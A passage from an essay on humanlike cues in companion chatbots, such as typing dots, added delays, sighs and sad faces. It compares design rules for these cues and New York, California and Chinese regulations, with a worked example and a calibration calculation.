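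Matching the cues to a system's competence also doesn't guarantee that users will view its mind accurately. A very competent tax assistant might get a high α by this standard, but its skill with tax forms is no reason to think it is pleased with the result.

### Allowing only cues that report a real state

Under a stricter rule, a cue would have to depend on the state that it appears to report. The subtraction used earlier for lamps and pianos gives a rough test:

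informativeness = P(cue | state) − P(cue | no such state)

A message that says "3 of 5 pages read" only when the software has read three pages scores close to 1. A face that turns sad at every goodbye scores 0 for any state that varies between goodbyes, because the expression appears regardless of the model's internal state.

This rule relates most closely to calibration. Designers following it keep cues that help people predict a chatbot's behaviour and remove those that only decorate it. The rule also applies to machine-like cues, such as a progress bar that fills at a constant speed while the server is stuck.

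A cue can be accurate and still mislead. Some people who saw a chatbot's "thinking" display felt that it was trying to understand them. The display may have been accurate, appearing only while the model was generating intermediate reasoning, but these users took it as a sign of care. Designers would need to test both whether a cue is accurate and what people take it to mean. A label such as "Generating a longer answer" is duller than "thinking" but probably less likely to mislead.

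Feelings are harder still, because nobody knows which state of a language model would count as sadness, so a strict regulator would ban every emotional cue. A developer might instead find an internal variable that rises when the model writes sad sentences and connect the avatar's face to it. The face would then reflect a real state, but users would still have no evidence that the chatbot felt sad.

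The rule would also be awkward to apply to fiction. An actor can cry without grieving, and someone who asks a chatbot to play a heartbroken pirate isn't asking for an accurate display of its processing.

### Letting users switch cues off

Letting people turn individual cues on or off suits the large differences between users. In the experiment with the nodding avatar, some people liked its "mhm" and others felt interrupted by it. A user with poor eyesight may need a voice but not want it to sigh. Adults who enjoy a theatrical companion could keep it that way, and other users could turn those cues off.

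Letting people turn off an avatar's face might also teach them that the face is an addition to the chatbot, since they would get the same kind of answers without it. People could learn the same about sighs from a menu item labelled "simulated sighs", even if they never used it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such controls change what people believe about a chatbot's mind.

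If people choose the cues for themselves, those who most want a companion to miss them are probably the least likely to turn off its sad face, and many others never open a settings menu. Most users would then keep the default, and a company paid by subscription has a reason to choose whatever default keeps people talking. Ferrario and colleagues describe this tension between companies' interest in engagement and the harms to users and institutions.

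### Restricting cues for children or companions

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to restrict humanlike features for children, which leaves adults some freedom and focuses on users whom the law already protects in other ways. Many teenagers use these products. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month (cited in Popular AI, 2026, *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*).

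A limit on companion products has a similar rationale. Their makers sell a relationship, so a false belief that the chatbot has feelings does more damage there than in a program that books trains. But people also confide in general-purpose chatbots, so a rule based on marketing would miss many conversations where that belief could do harm.

A rule based on age has gaps too, because an isolated adult can be as attached to a chatbot as any teenager. A company also can't treat children differently without finding out which users are children, which may mean checking everybody's age.

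### New York's twelve restricted features

New York's bill S9051B, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers any generative AI system that converses in writing or sound and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so a general-purpose assistant can count as a companion. The bill exempts chatbots for customer service, for research or technical assistance, and for a business's internal use, but the first two kinds are exempt only if they can't answer on other subjects.

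Four of the twelve features concern harmful content or safety: promoting self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; putting engagement ahead of safeguards; and sexual material. The other eight concern how humanlike the chatbot seems or how close it seems to the user. The table's right-hand column is an interpretation, since no court has yet applied the law.

| Restricted feature | What it might cover besides words |
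|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or feels human emotions | A sigh, a sob or a sad face |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | An avatar dressed as a doctor |
| Personal opinions or emotional appeals | A pleading tone of voice |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Admiring gasps |
| Unprompted questions or content about the user's emotions | A concerned look, perhaps |
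| Using personal details from more than 12 hours ago or an earlier session | Any response based on them |
| Deceiving minors about its "mechanical and non-sentient nature" | Any misleading output |
| Other simulated companionship or deception that the attorney general identifies | Potentially any design feature |

The operator may offer these features only after it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. A user's statement is enough to show that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. Adults will therefore get the restricted version until they pass an age check, unless the operator removes the features for everyone. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data.

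The January version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would have stopped a chatbot from using "I", "my" or "me" to describe itself and allowed injured people to sue. The later version dropped both provisions but broadened the restriction on flattery, which in January had covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety.

In support of New York's law, its sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, so that guilt keeps the users talking, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). Jim Steyer, head of the campaign group Common Sense Media, called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) also quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, who thinks several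 of the law's categories are too vague to show where ordinary responsiveness ends.

The forum's own examples, which Brinsa reports, show the problem. "I'm proud of you for telling me that" could be encouragement or illegal flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a peanut bar the next, the limit on old personal details might prevent the chatbot from warning them. That limit would stop a child from feeling that the chatbot had been thinking about them overnight, but it would also make the chatbot lose useful information.

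The law could also penalize a well-calibrated answer. It treats chatbots as non-sentient, and most experts would agree about current systems, but not with certainty. If a child asks whether the chatbot has feelings, "Probably not, but scientists don't know for sure" is close to what the evidence supports. A prosecutor could still argue that this answer misleads a credulous child about the chatbot's non-sentient nature.

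### California's rules for children

California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July. It replaces SB 243's provisions for minors, including the reminder every three hours (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Like SB 243, it covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it excludes stand-alone voice assistants and customer-service bots.

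GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text. Operators that admit children must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. They must also take such measures to prevent it from simulating romantic interest, praising the child disproportionately, claiming a special understanding of the child, or discouraging breaks. Push notifications are off by default. Memory of earlier conversations is also off by default, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. Sessions are limited to one hour and daily use to two hours, unless a parent changes the limits.

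Only the parent can change these defaults, so the protections don't depend on a lonely teenager turning off the features they like most. An operator can also avoid checking ages by giving every user the child protections.

California and New York differ in what a company has to prove. California requires reasonable measures, a risk assessment before release and independent audits, which leaves room for occasional errors. New York defines an unsafe feature as one that produces a listed result "at any point", so a company might be liable for a single bad reply to a child.

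California also requires operators to test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features in their interfaces, first by 2028 and then every two years. Operators could use the same sessions to ask children whether they think the chatbot misses them when they leave, but the law doesn't require it.

### China's measures

Five Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for anthropomorphic AI services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that simulate a person's personality, ways of thinking and style of communication in continuing emotional interaction with the public (World Internet Conference, 2026). They prohibit content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and content for minors that could provoke extreme emotional reactions. Providers are liable if they don't comply, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI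 companions takes force*.

China's rules on humanlike AI can cover a companion chatbot with no voice or face, because their scope depends on the emotional relationship with the user. The law firm Han Kun (2026) says the main concern is that humanlike behaviour draws users in, especially when a system responds to their emotional needs over a long period. Separate rules on "digital virtual humans", which deal with animated characters, were still a draft open for comment in April. China may therefore end up regulating a chatbot's conversation and its face under different rules.

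### Which rules reach timing, voice and movement

Which cues a rule covers depends partly on its verb. California's provision on feelings concerns "claiming", which most naturally means making a statement. A chatbot that said "I'm heartbroken" would be making a claim, but one that sobbed might not be. New York's provision covers outputs "suggesting" human emotion, and its definition of generative AI includes images, video and audio, so a sob or a sad expression would probably count.

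Neither verb fits timing well. An added delay produces no output. Typing dots appear on the screen, but ordinary interface software draws them, so a lawyer could argue that they aren't an output of the AI. New York's attorney general could still add delays or typing dots by regulation as features that simulate companionship. Ethicists may overlook timing for a similar reason. Ferrario and colleagues treat latency as a technical property that becomes an ethical matter only if humanlike cues change its effects.

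Existing laws therefore cover words best, voices and faces less certainly, and timing hardly at all. This roughly matches the evidence on text chatbots, where words affect mind attribution more clearly than pauses do. Designers can still make a chatbot imitate hesitation even when it isn't allowed to claim it has feelings.

### A worked example: five cues in one companion (author's own analysis)

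Juno is a hypothetical companion chatbot with a voice and an animated face. A user writes that her sister has stopped speaking to her. Juno's reply is ready after one second, but the server delays it for three more. Typing dots show for all four seconds. Juno sighs before it speaks. Later, while looking something up, it displays "Searching: 3 of 5 pages read". When the user says goodbye, Juno looks disappointed.

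| Cue | Remove humanlike cues | Real states only | User's switch | New York's law, for a minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing dots | Remove | Keep only while the model is writing | User decides | Probably allowed |
| Added three-second delay | Remove | Remove | User decides, if told about it | Probably allowed |
| Sigh | Remove | Remove | User decides | Probably banned |
| Sad face at goodbye | Remove | Remove | User decides | Probably banned |
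| Progress message | Keep, if worded impersonally | Keep, if accurate | User decides | Allowed |

The typing dots are the most useful example of how the rules conflict. They stay on the screen for four seconds, but the model is writing for only one of them, so they are accurate a quarter of the time. Removing the added delay would make them accurate throughout, but they would still suggest a person typing, so a strict ban on humanlike cues would replace them with a plain bar.

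The delay is the hardest cue for a user to judge, because a deliberately delayed reply looks exactly like a slow one. A switch to turn it off can help only if the company discloses the delay, for example by labelling the setting "wait before replying". Once people know about it, the pause may stop seeming thoughtful, which would defeat its purpose. New York's law might not restrict the delay, even when the user is ten years old.

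The sigh and the sad face have the same result in the table, but the sigh comes mid-conversation and mainly adds sympathy, while the sad face appears just as the user is leaving and could make her stay. The sigh probably wouldn't violate California law, but the sad face might violate the state's provision on discouraging breaks, even if it isn't a claim to have feelings.

If a user asked Juno for a ghost story, the sigh would be part of the performance. A switch, off by default, could let adults turn on theatrical cues like this without making them a support companion's normal behaviour. The case for letting anyone turn on the sad goodbye is weaker, because the user who wants it may be the one who finds it hardest to leave.

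The progress message satisfies every rule. Wording such as "Searching your messages from Tuesday" would be accurate and impersonal, but in New York the search itself might be illegal if the user is a minor and the messages are personal. Removing the progress message would hide the search without making it lawful.

### Evidence that changing a cue improves calibration

Direct evidence is almost entirely missing. Ferrario and colleagues describe a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein of experiments on humanlike cues in text chatbots. It found that the cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses, including attitudes, rapport, trust and behaviour, and that the effect varied with the type of cue and the task. This suggests that removing cues would make chatbots slightly less appealing on average, but it doesn't show whether users' beliefs would become more accurate.

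In experiments that measured mind attribution, removing a robot's eyes lowered ratings of its agency and experience, and some combinations of chatbot cues also changed ratings. But a lower rating is an improvement only if people had attributed too much mind to the system before.

A simple calculation shows how the two can come apart. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a person gives and the truth, which counts as 1 or 0, so a lower score is better. Suppose a companion keeps notes on earlier chats but works from transcripts and can't hear a user's tone. With a warm voice and a face, a user puts the chance that it remembers at 80% and the chance that it can hear distress at 60%. The score is

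((0.8 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.20

Without the voice and face, the user lowers both estimates by 40 points, to 40% and 20%. The score is still (0.36 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.20. The user attributes much less to the companion but is no better calibrated. Researchers who reported only the average rating would have considered the change a success.

Researchers could run this test on capacities that a chatbot is known to have or lack, such as memory, access to a camera or the ability to act without instructions. For feelings, they could instead use the comparison between interfaces described earlier. They would need to record separately how long people use the chatbot and how much they like it, because a dull chatbot that nobody uses would produce few false beliefs but also few benefits.

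New York's law may provide a natural experiment, because the features an operator is allowed to offer a user change when the user turns 18. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds in New York, and then compare both groups with people of the same ages in a state without such a rule. An age difference of a few months should have little effect by itself, and the second comparison would help to remove any effect it has. The study would fail if companies gave everyone the restricted version. It would also have to include 18-year-olds who never complete the age check, because those who complete it may be the ones who most want a companion with feelings.
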